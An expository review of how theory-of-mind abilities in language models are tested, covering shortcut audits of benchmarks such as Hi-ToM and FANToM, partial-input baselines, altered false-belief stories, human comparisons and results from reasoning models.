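A common reply to the sceptics is that a long enough list of rules becomes a less plausible explanation than a single belief. Suppose Maya could learn where the letter is in eight ways, such as seeing it, reading a note or hearing Tom rummage, and her belief affects ten things she might do, such as where she looks, what she tells a friend and whether she blames Tom. Connecting each source of information directly to each action takes 8 × 10 = 80 rules. If a single variable represents her belief, the system needs only eight links into it and ten out of it, or 18 in total.

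Povinelli and Vonk accept that mental states could be the more economical explanation for some imaginable data, but they deny that this is true of chimpanzee behaviour. They argue that an animal that infers mental states must also have the behavioural categories from which it infers them, so attributing both is less economical than attributing the categories alone. Heyes doubts the appeal to simplicity altogether. She argues that nobody has measured which account is simpler for an animal, and that a simpler account is not more likely to be true without some reason to expect simplicity in this case.

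Her objection is fairly strong for language models. A system with billions of parameters can easily store 80 rules, so saving space is a poor reason to assume that it doesn't. A better argument is that a belief variable makes it easier to use new information. If Maya gains a ninth source of information, such as the green light on her keyring, a system with a belief variable needs only one new link to adjust all ten predictions, while a list of separate rules needs ten new entries. If a model learns what the light means and immediately revises its predictions of where Maya will look, what she will say and whether she will be surprised, it is doing something we wouldn't expect from a list of separate rules.

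The more the variable in the middle behaves like a belief, the less it matters whether we call it one. If it can be wrong, if Tom's reputation for joking affects whether it changes, and if it combines with what Maya wants, then a sceptic who calls it "the last place she had information about" and denies that it is a belief is disagreeing largely about the word.

Kano and colleagues describe a proposal by Apperly and Butterfill that people have two systems for reading minds. A fast one, present from infancy, records where someone last encountered an object. A slower one represents beliefs in full, including beliefs about what something is. Suppose Maya watches a letter go into a grey bag without knowing that the bag is Tom's. The fast system would predict that she expects to find the letter in Tom's bag, whereas the slower one would take into account that she doesn't know whose bag it is.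 Tests about moved objects mostly can't distinguish the two systems.

### Does a model trained on words have only word statistics?

Many people reject all this for language models on the general ground that a model that learned from word statistics has only word statistics. That conclusion follows only if what a system learns from limits what it can come to represent. Heyes separates learning from representation in the debate about animals. She writes that a claim about theory of mind is mainly about what an animal represents, while theories of learning are mainly about how it acquires its knowledge. An animal could in principle acquire the concept of seeing by association, or inherit a simple behaviour rule.

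Arithmetic shows why the premise is false in general. Suppose a system is trained only to continue strings such as "27 + 48 =". It could memorise the sums of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, which is too many to memorise. If it reliably completes ten-digit sums it has never seen, it has learned some way to add, even though its training rewarded it only for predicting the next character.

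The phrase "word statistics" also has two meanings. It can mean counts of which words appear near which others, and a system with only these counts would indeed have little information about Maya. Or it can mean the probability of any continuation given any preceding text. In that sense, "drawer" is likely after Maya's story partly because the people who write such stories think about what their characters know. A system could estimate this probability by working out what Maya believes, but it may not, so it would be just as mistaken to argue that a model must understand people if it predicts social behaviour well.

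A better sceptical argument is that even if training could produce a mental-state model, ordinary text may rarely favour one. Training rewards correct predictions, whatever produces them, so it favours a mental-state model only where one predicts better than simpler methods. If shortcuts and behaviour rules together predict 98 of 100 passages about people as well as a mental-state model would, only the other two passages favour learning one. Hu and colleagues add that a language model can bring helpful associations to a test that contains no giveaway wording. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a language model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens.

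Human writers decided what their characters would do by thinking about what those characters knew, and the training text contains their decisions. A model that predicts what a character will do might therefore be reproducing the results of the writers' thinking without working out what the character knows.

The comparison with the chess player is imperfect, because he needs a grandmaster to answer every position that arises, while no writer has answered a newly written story. Block himself says that a machine equipped to learn and solve problems could be intelligent in its own right, even though people built it. Two passages in 100 also adds up to a great many when the training text contains trillions of words. The sceptic's case justifies starting with a fairly high probability that a model uses shortcuts or behaviour rules, perhaps mixed with some tracking of beliefs. Later evidence should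 still count, and the right starting probability may differ between a small early model and a much more capable recent one.

### People may not infer beliefs either

In much of everyday life, people may not need to think about each other's beliefs, though comparisons with people usually assume that this is how they pass these tests. When a queue moves forward, most of us expect the next person to step up without considering what she wants. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people who are cooperating can rely on social norms, with very little thought about each other's minds. Thinking about what someone else thinks takes time and effort, and it becomes more useful when the other person may be trying to deceive you.

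Povinelli and Vonk suspect that humans, too, rely on behavioural categories in much, and perhaps most, of their dealings with each other. Under their "reinterpretation" hypothesis, our ancestors could already predict behaviour as chimpanzees do, and humans later evolved a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of mental states. Someone might therefore use a behaviour rule to predict where Maya will search, and only afterwards explain her search by saying "she thinks it's in the drawer".

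Psychologists also disagree about what people do when they consider another mind. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) contrasts the view that people use something like a theory with simulation theory, the view that they ask what they themselves would do in the other person's position. Hu and colleagues mention that people may sometimes judge someone's mind directly from visible features. If either alternative to the theory view is right, a language model could perform exactly the same computation as people without using anything like a theory.

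A human-level score on a test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If people answer an item with a behaviour rule, a model that uses the same rule meets even the demanding standard of computation-matching, though neither the people nor the model inferred a belief. Wagner and colleagues divide the task into deciding whether to think about someone's mind and then working out what is in it. Most tests make the decision obvious. When the researchers asked models what depth of reasoning about minds was needed for each question in two existing tests, GPT-4o, now an old model, was nearly perfect. Doing well on those tests doesn't show that a model would consider Dana's beliefs when nobody asks about them.

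### What a test would have to show

Researchers testing for behaviour-matching need a broad sample of situations and the answers people give, including how often they disagree. If 60% of readers expect Dana to forgive Lee, a model that gives forgiveness a probability of 0.6 has matched them, regardless of how it computed that probability. Good results justify expecting similar results in similar situations. Hu and colleagues object that people use theory of mind in so many ways that no list of behaviours could cover them all.

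Showing that a language model represents another person's mental state requires cases, such as the joking phone call and the green light, where doing so would lead to different predictions from both behaviour rules and shortcuts. The evidence is stronger if several predictions change together as they would if a single belief changed. Other relevant evidence includes whether the model's predictions agree with its explanations, and whether researchers can find and alter an internal representation of the belief.

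To test for computation-matching, researchers would have to establish how people solve a particular problem and then look for signs of the same process in the model, such as similar errors and difficulty with the same items. A perfect score can be evidence against a match. If people often fail to notice that Maya doesn't know whose bag it is, a model that never makes this mistake is probably using a different process.

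A test can show that the computation is theory-like only if it makes the model reason from actions back to their causes and apply the same principle in new settings. Hu and colleagues recommend AGENT, a test by Shu and colleagues, as an example. Researchers can use it to train a system on scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then test the system on scenes where the shorter route is a hole in a barrier. In Dana's case, a tester could tell the model that she turned down Lee's invitation to dinner and ask why. She may doubt that he is sorry, or she may believe him and still be angry. If the tester then adds that she told a friend how sincere he sounded, the model should treat anger as the more likely explanation and predict that another apology won't help much.

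## Checking test questions for shortcuts

Researchers can measure how well a shortcut, such as "name the first place", does on a test by writing it as a small program and counting how many questions the program answers correctly. If the program does as well as a language model, the language model's score is very weak evidence that the model tracks what the characters believe.

The hard part is thinking of rules to try. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues used a language model to generate rules, then used those rules to audit eight theory-of-mind benchmarks.

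### How the audit works

The researchers first give the language model a small sample of questions with their correct answers, balanced across kinds of question and answer. The model then lists rules that might produce those answers without reasoning about minds, such as "choose the last place mentioned" or "choose the longest option".

The researchers turn each rule into a program and run it on questions outside the sample, since a rule can fit a small sample by luck. They compare its accuracy, A, with a baseline, A₀, which is the score from random guessing or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. The rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

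A − A₀ ≥ 0.2 and p < 0.05

where p is the probability that a rule no better than the baseline would do this well by luck.

Suppose "drawer" is the right answer to 55% of the questions about Maya. The baseline is then 55%, so a rule has to score at least 75%. A rule that gets 15 out of 20 right meets this first condition but narrowly fails the second, because a rule that was right 55% of the time would do at least that well in about 5.5% of such tests. A rule that gets 75 out of 100 right meets both. The researchers repeat the whole search three times.

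The audit can still miss a rule that works on only some of the questions. Suppose 30 of 100 two-choice stories contain a phrase that always gives the answer away, and the other 70 contain no cue. A program that uses the phrase and otherwise guesses will get about 30 + 35 = 65 right. That is only 15 points above guessing, so the audit would not count the rule as a shortcut, even though 30 of the questions can be answered without understanding the story.

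### A score for giveaway wording

The other half of the audit checks whether simple features of the text, such as an option's length or the number of words it shares with the story, are linked to the right answer. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the answer. Dividing this by the original uncertainty gives a score from 0 (the feature gives no information about the answer) to 1 (the feature fully determines it). The researchers average all the features' scores and flag a benchmark if the average is at least 0.15.

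Take a yes-or-no feature that indicates the right answer 90% of the time, on questions where both answers are equally common. Before looking at the feature, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards, it is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the feature's score is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53, far above the threshold. But if the researchers also measure four features that carry no information, the average is 0.53 / 5 ≈ 0.11, and the benchmark passes. Even a feature that always gave the answer away would pass in the company of six useless ones, since 1/7 is about 0.14.

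The search for rules might still catch such a cue, because the audit flags any benchmark that fails either half. But that depends on the language model suggesting the right rule. A simple improvement would be to check the highest individual score as well as the average.

### What the audit found

Four of the eight benchmarks failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. ToMATO, MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM and OpenToM passed. OpenToM used a causal graph to remove misleading cues about feelings.

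Hi-ToM had the most serious problem. He, Wu and colleagues generated its stories with a program (*HI-TOM*, 2023). Each story puts five characters in a room with an object. The characters take turns moving the object or leaving it alone, and then walk out. In half of the stories, some of them later lie to each other about where it is. The questions range from where the object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. Each question has 15 options, so guessing scores about 6.7%.

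He et al. tried to prevent shortcuts in Hi-ToM. In some earlier datasets, the right answer was always one of the last two containers in the story. In Hi-ToM, the right answers were spread fairly evenly through the story, with 19% to 29% in each quarter.

Zhong and colleagues nevertheless found a rule that scores 95% overall, and 99% on questions with three or four nested beliefs. The rule answers with the place where the object was when the outermost character, the first one named in the question, left. Checking where the answers appear in the story could not have revealed this rule, because it combines a name in the question with an event in the story.

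For a question about one person's belief, such as "Where does Maya think the letter is?", this behaviour rule works for a good reason. It should fail on many nested questions. Suppose Tom leaves while the letter is in the drawer, and Maya sees someone move it to the bag before she leaves too. The correct answer to "Where does Maya think Tom thinks the letter is?" is the drawer, but the rule gives the bag. The rule can score 99% on Hi-ToM only if the test has very few questions like this, or if the answer key has the wrong answers to them.

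The evidence against the other three is more mixed. The audit found that in ToMi, the final container is always the right answer to questions containing "really" or "now", and the first container is nearly always right for questions about the "beginning". But these questions ask where the object is or was, so the rules are correct ways to answer them. The paper reports 75% accuracy from the two rules alone. Of the 1,861 ToMi questions that Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3, 519 were factual, so getting all of those right and guessing on the rest would give about 64%. Neither figure shows that a simple rule can answer the questions about beliefs.

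In the ExploreToM benchmark, 58% of the questions ask about a room, and a program that names the only room in the story, or the most prominent one, gets 98% of them right. Choosing the last container answers 72% of the remaining questions correctly, for a total of 87%. A question about rooms in a one-room story is too easy to test much, but the answer isn't spurious. *Explore Theory of Mind* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, calls a question "interesting" if asking about a different character would change the answer. Keeping only those questions should remove many that the room rule can answer.

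FANToM, a set of conversations whose participants know different things, has a clearer flaw in its two-choice factual questions. Any option saying that the text "does not provide" the information is always wrong.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions about where things are, including where people believe they are, are more prone to shortcuts than questions about intentions. But the comparison uses eight benchmarks from different research groups, and the method may favour that result, because it is much easier to write a program that picks the last container than one that picks the kindest motive. Intention questions might still contain shortcuts that a language model could use but a short program could not.

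### Whether a model uses the shortcut

An audit shows that a shortcut is enough to pass a test, but not whether any particular language model uses it. GPT-4o scored more than 10% lower than the shortcut programs on the four flagged benchmarks. It would have matched their scores if it had consistently followed the same rules.

Hi-ToM gives stronger evidence, because the shortcut of using the outermost character's exit works best on the questions that look hardest. When He and colleagues tested GPT-4 in June 2023, it was nearly perfect at saying where an object really was but did much worse as the questions nested more beliefs. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), which still uses Hi-ToM as a test, also describes performance as falling with each added layer. A model using the shortcut would not show this decline.

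GPT-4 seems to have often used a different, less successful shortcut, ignoring the outer characters in a nested-belief question and giving the innermost one's belief. Its answers to questions with two, three and four nested beliefs matched its own answer about a single belief 72%, 65% and 60% of the time. The corresponding correct answers matched only 31%, 21% and 22% of the time. An audit that looks for successful rules would miss this shortcut because it usually leads to wrong answers. For the same reason, it would miss GPT-4-Turbo's tendency, in its mistakes on OpenToM, to predict good reactions to considerate people.

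Comparing a model's scores on questions where a shortcut works and questions where it doesn't can give better evidence that the model uses the shortcut. Steele and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter model on questions about what one character thinks another believes. The model scored 94% when the story mentioned only one colour, so that copying it was enough, but 28% when the story mentioned two. Guessing would have scored 50%, but the model tended to give the object's real colour. A model that tracked the belief should have done well on both kinds of question.

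A model trained on a flawed benchmark is much more likely to use the shortcut. Training on Hi-ToM can teach a model that focusing on when the outermost character left leads to correct answers, while a model that has never seen the benchmark has no particular reason to focus on this. Zhong and colleagues became suspicious when a model they had trained on Hi-ToM got over 95% of the third- and fourth-order questions right, compared with 89.5% of the simpler ones. The model also gave incoherent explanations.

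They then trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on ExploreToM and tested them on Hi-ToM. They used three training methods: teaching the model the right answers directly, reinforcement learning (rewarding right answers) with written reasoning, and reinforcement learning without it. The ranges below cover all three methods.

| Model | ExploreToM before | ExploreToM after | Hi-ToM before | Hi-ToM after |
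|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 49.5% | 93.2–96.4% | 38.5% | 31.3–32.5% |
| 7 billion | 62.0% | 94.3–96.1% | 43.6% | 34.0–35.3% |

Whatever the models learned from ExploreToM, it did not help them with other stories about what people believe. Zhong and colleagues blame the shortcuts, and they point out that the larger model gained almost no advantage on ExploreToM, as one would expect if the rules were easy to learn. (Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for an advantage.)

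Training on a single test can also lower scores on other tests when the training questions have no known shortcut. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the correct answers to OpenToM, which had passed the audit, its score on ToMATO fell from 67.5% to 56.8%. Training it on OpenToM through reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the ToMATO score to 70.4%. The same method lowered Hi-ToM scores when the training questions came from ExploreToM, so ExploreToM's shortcuts may well be part of the reason for that drop. A cleaner experiment would train one model on unfiltered ExploreToM questions and another on an equal number with the easy ones removed.

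### Answering without the story

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without guessing what they are. A partial-input baseline is a model that they train and test on only part of each question, such as the answer options without the story. If it does much better than chance, that part must contain clues to the correct answer. For example, Sap and colleagues gave GPT-3 a question about what will happen to Tracy, who has just had a baby. Readers can reject one of the options, that she will throw the baby at a wall, without seeing the story.

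Guo, Li and Haffari (2023), in *DeSIQ*, found an extreme shortcut in Social-IQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos of people interacting. They trained T5-small, a small language model, to choose among the four answer options without seeing the video or the question. It was right 100% of the time. On a newer version of the benchmark, it scored 63%, compared with 25% for guessing.

To find out why, they swapped options between questions. When they replaced the right answer with one from an unrelated question, the model still chose it every time. When they instead replaced the wrong options with right answers to other questions, its score fell to 25%. The model had learned what right answers to Social-IQ questions generally look like, which had nothing to do with the people in the video.

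Guo and colleagues repaired the benchmark by using correct answers from other questions as the wrong options. A model given only the options then did little better than chance. But the repair created another cue, because only the correct option had been written for the question. In one setup, T5-small scored 62% from the question and options alone, and 73% when also given the video. Some of that 62% may come from sensible expectations about people, but matching the answer's topic to the question's would also help.

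A strong partial-input baseline has the same limitation as a successful rule. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) compares training such a baseline to forcing a student to learn from questions with the relevant context missing. The student has to find tricks, but might still learn the proper method if given the whole question.

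One study examined natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In one dataset, a model that saw only the second sentence was right 70% of the time, while a model that saw both was right 91% of the time. The researchers then took examples that a simple model had answered correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right answer changed. For example, they changed a girl walking an ox through a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the second sentence, that she was riding in a desert, true. The model that saw both sentences got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six kinds of change, and 42% for the sixth. It had mostly learned to use the first sentence, even though it could have answered many of its training examples without it.

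*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended earlier work to more tasks and found that models trained on whole questions sometimes still relied on cues in one part, depending on the task and the dataset.

A low score from a partial-input baseline also does not rule out shortcuts. If the order in which a story mentions the drawer and the bag hints at the answer, a model that sees only the question and the options cannot use that cue. It would score 50% even though the shortcut remains.

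### How often researchers check

Many benchmarks have not been checked for shortcuts. *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation* (Soubki and Rambow, 2025) reviewed 16 studies that introduced theory-of-mind tests for language models. Nearly all checked for problems a person could spot, but only six analysed the finished questions for patterns a machine might exploit. Every study that reported a model beating people on some measure omitted that analysis.

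Soubki and Rambow then trained three small, old language models on four of the benchmarks. The models averaged between 97% and 100% on the three kinds of question in SimpleToM, and 93% and 97% on two versions of BigToM. Language models had also done very well on both benchmarks in the original studies. On FANToM and Common-ToM, where models in the original studies had scored well below human level, the small models scored between 49% and 66%.

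The results support the suspicion that some impressive scores came from easy or flawed questions. But SimpleToM may be easy for a legitimate reason, because a small model that scores 100% could have learned a sound rule about how people behave. The small models were also trained on each benchmark, whereas the high scores in the original studies mostly came from large models that were not. A pattern in SimpleToM's questions can explain a large model's success only if it is also common in ordinary text or matches something the model already tends to do.

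Testing small models and looking for rules that predict the answers can give conflicting results, so neither check can replace the other. The small models did poorly on FANToM, but Zhong and colleagues found rules that are right 86% of the time on the FANToM questions they cover. One rule answers "yes" to whether someone knows something if that person's name appears in a short excerpt of the conversation. The small models may have been unable to find this link, or it may not exist in many of the questions that Soubki and Rambow used.

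### What a low score means

Shortcuts in a test make a high score harder to interpret, but they can also make a low score stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability being tested. Sap and colleagues made this argument about GPT-3 in 2022. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 had answered 90–100% of ToMi's factual questions correctly, but only 55–60% of those about beliefs. Sap and colleagues acknowledged that a model might find surface patterns in the test, or even work out the algorithm that generated it. They reasoned that since GPT-3 did badly despite this possible help, it might have even less ability than its score suggested.

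The argument is sound if the model could have found the shortcut. It is much weaker for a rule as obscure as the one in Hi-ToM, which a model might never discover without practice. GPT-4o's failure to match that rule doesn't weaken its score as evidence about how well it understands beliefs.

### Passing an audit

An audit can show only that a benchmark is free of the shortcuts the auditors tested for. Zhong and colleagues estimate that language models find 80% of simple shortcuts, but such an estimate can cover only known shortcuts. They acknowledge that the benchmarks they passed may still contain others.

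More complicated programs can also do much of the reasoning that a test seems to require. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built one for MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, both of which had passed. A language model first translates each story into a list of simple actions, such as moving, opening and telling. The program then goes through the list, rejects any action that is impossible at that point, and records where everything is and what each character has seen or heard. The language model answers the question from this record.

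With the program's help, GPT-4o's score rose from 61% to 88% on MMToM-QA and from 42% to 89% on MuMA-ToM. People score 82.5% and 93.5%, respectively. The largest gain on MMToM-QA was on questions about what a character wants, from 43.5% to 85.7%, although Zhong and colleagues consider such questions hard to answer by tracking events alone.

Yi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks mainly test whether a model can follow events. Working out what Maya saw is part of predicting correctly where she will look, and GPT-4o still had to infer beliefs and goals from the program's record, so the program is not a shortcut in the usual sense. Of the remaining mistakes, the researchers examined 40, and 27 of those were errors of reasoning from a correct record. But the program had already worked out who saw and heard what, which is most of what a behaviour rule needs. A system that kept such a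 record and applied the rule "people look where they last saw or heard the object was" might answer many of the belief questions without representing any beliefs.

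## Changing the story to see whether the answer follows

An audit examines the questions in a test. To find out what a particular model's answers depend on, researchers can make a small change to a story and ask the same question again.

Some changes should reverse the answer. Suppose Tom moves Maya's letter to a clear plastic bag hanging opposite the door. She will see the letter as she walks in, so the right answer is now "bag". Other changes should make no difference, such as renaming Maya, replacing the letter with a ticket, or mentioning the bag before the drawer.

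A good test needs some changes that should leave the answer the same and some that should reverse it. With only one kind, a system could pass by always answering "drawer" or by switching its answer after any change.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In early 2023, Michal Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* tested GPT models on 40 false-belief stories, some about moved objects and others about mislabeled containers. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of the container stories. Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam" in the freezer, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating", and the right answer is "jam", because she thinks the container holds jam. Kosinski later reported that GPT-4 solved such stories 90% of the time.

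Tomer Ullman replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In some of his versions, the container is transparent, the character can't read, or she filled the container and wrote the label herself. When the character could see what was inside, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to the word on the label.

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) turned Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations into a test of 183 questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of the questions about beliefs on the original moved-object stories. It got none right when the returning character could see the object, either because the containers were transparent or because the object was *on* something instead of *in* it. Pi and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 18.8% on transparent containers with the wrong label.

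Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so GPT-4's errors were systematic. It kept giving the answer that had been right before the change.

Shapira and colleagues also wrote true-belief controls, in which the label is accurate, and nearly all the newer GPT models did well on them. But a system that always names what the label says would pass both the original stories and these controls. It fails only when the character has better information than the label. The table shows how some simple strategies would do on pairs of stories that differ only in whether the mislabelled container is transparent:

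| Strategy | Original right | Transparent right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what the label says | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Name what is really inside | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Work out what the character believes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters because a weak model can do well on altered stories for a bad reason. An older GPT-3 model, davinci-002, got 66.7% of the transparent moved-object questions right, compared with GPT-4's 0%, but davinci-002 may have been more inclined to say where the object really was.

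### From a failed story to a shortcut

The sceptic argues that a system that models people's beliefs would give the right answer after such a small change. GPT-4 did not, so the sceptic concludes that it must have used a shortcut on the original stories.

The argument's strength depends largely on the first premise. Suppose a shortcut would fail 95% of transparent-container stories. If a system with a mental-state model would fail only 5% of them, each failure favours the shortcut by 19 to 1. But if that system would fail half of them, because it often missed that people can see into transparent containers, the ratio would be only 1.9 to 1.

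Shapira and colleagues concede that these stories require some knowledge of physics, which "presumably a blind baby would not have either". They reply that GPT-4 also did badly on stories without this complication. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's moved-object stories but 52% on a sample adapted from ToMi, even after they excluded questions about what one character thinks another believes. But some ToMi stories are ambiguous too, such as the one about Oliver and the stockings, so this comparison doesn't isolate reasoning about beliefs either.

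They also suggest two other reasons why models might fail. People rarely write about a character who looks into a container and sees what is there, so models may predict a more surprising story. Companies also train chatbots to be helpful, so chatbots may treat every detail as important, including a label the character doesn't need to read. The second explanation seems incomplete, because a model that treated every detail as important should also use the word "transparent".

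### What GPT-4 was missing

Pi and colleagues tested the first premise by spelling out the steps that lead from the container being transparent to Anna's belief. If GPT-4 failed because it missed one of those steps, adding that step to the story should help it answer correctly. They used 14 scenarios and collected 20 answers to each version from each model.

| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
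|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| The story adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |

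Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped, but both models still did worse than guessing. GPT-4 reached 90% only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

The last two rows test other explanations for that jump. The extra sentence puts more text between the label and the question, and it refers to something going on in Anna's mind. But the sentence about recognising the label does both of these things too, and GPT-4 scored only 27% with it. (The researchers designed these two versions after seeing the earlier results, whereas they had registered the main experiment in advance.)

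Pi and colleagues have good evidence against the simplest shortcut, which is to always name what the label says, because a model using it would have kept failing. They conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond mere pattern matching but lacks robust, human-like theory of mind, because it fails to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

That failure isn't obviously separate from theory of mind, however. Working out what a person knows from what is in front of her is the first step in the causal graph for Maya, from what she perceives to what she believes. "She recognises what is inside" comes close to stating Anna's belief outright. GPT-4 still had to choose that belief over the label and infer what she loves eating, but the story had already done much of the work. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could use a belief when the story supplied it, and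 often failed to derive that belief from what Anna could see. (A behaviour rule such as "people look where they last saw the object" also depends on working out what someone sees, so these failures count against it too.)

### What the failures reveal about the successes

Even if a model fails an altered story because it isn't tracking beliefs, we don't know how it passed the original. It might use one method when a story looks familiar and another when it doesn't. Someone who has heard a riddle many times may give the usual answer to a changed version, but we wouldn't infer that they had never understood the original.

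Shapira and colleagues write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. But they also say that a failure doesn't rule out abilities the model has and didn't use. Their evidence supports conclusions about reliability much better than conclusions about how GPT-4 reached its correct answers.

Testing several kinds of change can reveal more than testing one, because different shortcuts predict different patterns of failure. In *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026) wrote ten kinds of change and tested them on six open models from 2023 and 2024. The models averaged 67.2% on unaltered stories and 66.7% on stories with irrelevant details. They did much worse on changes that should have reversed the answer, averaging 38.9% when containers were transparent and 32.9% when a preposition changed, for example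 from "in" to "on".

The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Unaltered stories | Transparent container |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Vicuna 33B | 27.3% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 42.9% |

Mixtral behaved almost as if the character were always mistaken, and Vicuna leaned towards the true contents. Llama 3 followed neither rule, since it was right about every unaltered story and nearly half of the transparent ones. Judging from the percentages, each cell contains at most 14 answers, so small differences mean little, but a fall from 13 right out of 14 to 1 out of 14 is large.

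Nickel and colleagues also had the models state the character's belief after each sentence before answering. This raised the average on unaltered stories to 89.6%, but it helped much less with transparent containers, raising the average only to 43.5%. With changed prepositions, the average fell to 24.2%. The method helped most when a known trickster gave the character misleading information, raising the average from 36.1% to 61.1%. Writing out the steps evidently makes some facts about the character easier for the model to use, but it doesn't help much if the model leaves out what the character can see.

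### How well people do

The sceptic's argument also assumes that people would pass. Nickel and colleagues did not test people on their altered stories, though they say this would provide a critical baseline. Without it, we can't tell whether a model scored 40% because it failed to understand minds or because the question was badly written.

People make mistakes even on straightforward stories. On the 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used to compare 41 open-weight models, the 613 participants who remained after exclusions answered correctly 82.7% of the time. We don't conclude from their mistakes that people lack theory of mind. People get bored or misread things, and a model's mistakes may have quite different causes. But a mistake that people also make isn't good evidence that a model works differently from them.

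The same study builds both kinds of change into its design. Each of its 12 scenarios has 16 versions, one for every combination of four two-way choices:

- whether the character sees the object move
- whether the last sentence says that she "thinks" the object is somewhere or "looks for" it there
- which place the passage mentions first
- which place it mentions last

Only the first choice should change the answer. A system that always named the first place, the last place or the original place would get 96 of the 192 passages right.

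Fourteen of the models were sensitive to what the character saw, even after Trott and colleagues corrected for running 41 tests. The best models scored 74.5%. Order of mention cannot explain a score above 50% here, so those models were responding to something connected with what the character saw, although it could have been a phrase such as "while he is away".

Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 8 percentage points higher on average. The amount of training text and whether the model had learned to follow instructions made no clear difference. The best results came from a 13-billion-parameter model, even though the sample included one with 32 billion.

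### Can a model's probabilities explain people's answers?

People learn a great deal about other minds from language, so perhaps the patterns in text are enough to explain how they do on these stories. Trott and colleagues tested this by using each model's log odds to predict the answers of individual people. They compared two statistical models:

person's answer ← log odds + wording + order of mention

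person's answer ← log odds + wording + order of mention + whether the character saw the move

If the log odds already captured everything about the character's knowledge that affects people's answers, the extra term in the second model would not improve its predictions.

Suppose a language model gives log odds of 0.5 for two versions of a passage, one in which the character sees the move and one in which she doesn't. If 20% of people choose the original place in the first version and 80% in the second, the log odds can't explain the difference, because they are the same for both.

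The extra term improved the predictions for all 41 language models. The statistic that measures the improvement ranged from 123.6 to 195.4, whereas it would normally be below 4 if the term added nothing. What the character saw also affected people's answers more than any model's. The best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

So training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime did not give these models human-level sensitivity to what a character knows. Other language models might still reach it, because the sample left out the leading closed models, and larger models in the sample predicted people's answers better. Even if a model accounted for people's answers completely, that would show only that its probabilities contain the relevant information, not that people use the same process.

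### A bias that people share

Changing "looks for" to "thinks" makes both people and models more likely to answer with the original location, even though the facts that should determine the answer stay the same. This is probably because English speakers often use "thinks" when they doubt what follows. A researcher who tested only models might take the effect as a sign that the models rely on a shortcut.

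A language model could learn this association from text. Trott and colleagues found that the effect on people was at the 49th percentile of the effects on the 41 models, so patterns in language could explain all of this bias in people, although they couldn't explain people's sensitivity to what the character saw.

A change that "should make no difference" may therefore affect competent human readers too. Before counting a model's response to such a change as a mistake, researchers need to know how people respond to it.

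### Reasoning models

The models in the 2023 dispute answered immediately. Companies later trained "reasoning" models to write out a long chain of steps before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of these models on altered stories. The researchers wrote new stories based on Ullman's principles because his own had been online for years and newer models might have trained on them.

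There were 14 stories, two for each of seven kinds of change. A model got full marks for a correct answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning was close or it later corrected itself. These are the average scores:

| Model | Transparent container or "on" in moved-object stories (4 stories) | All other changes (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 90% |
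| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 25% | 85% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 0% | 70% |

The stories on the right seem to include the transparent container with the wrong label, if the numbering follows Ullman's. GPT-4 had scored about 20% on stories of that kind. Claude (with reasoning on), DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 got both of the new ones right. Two stories are too few to estimate a success rate, but capable models typically no longer fail consistently on this change, and the three tested here are older than today's leading models.

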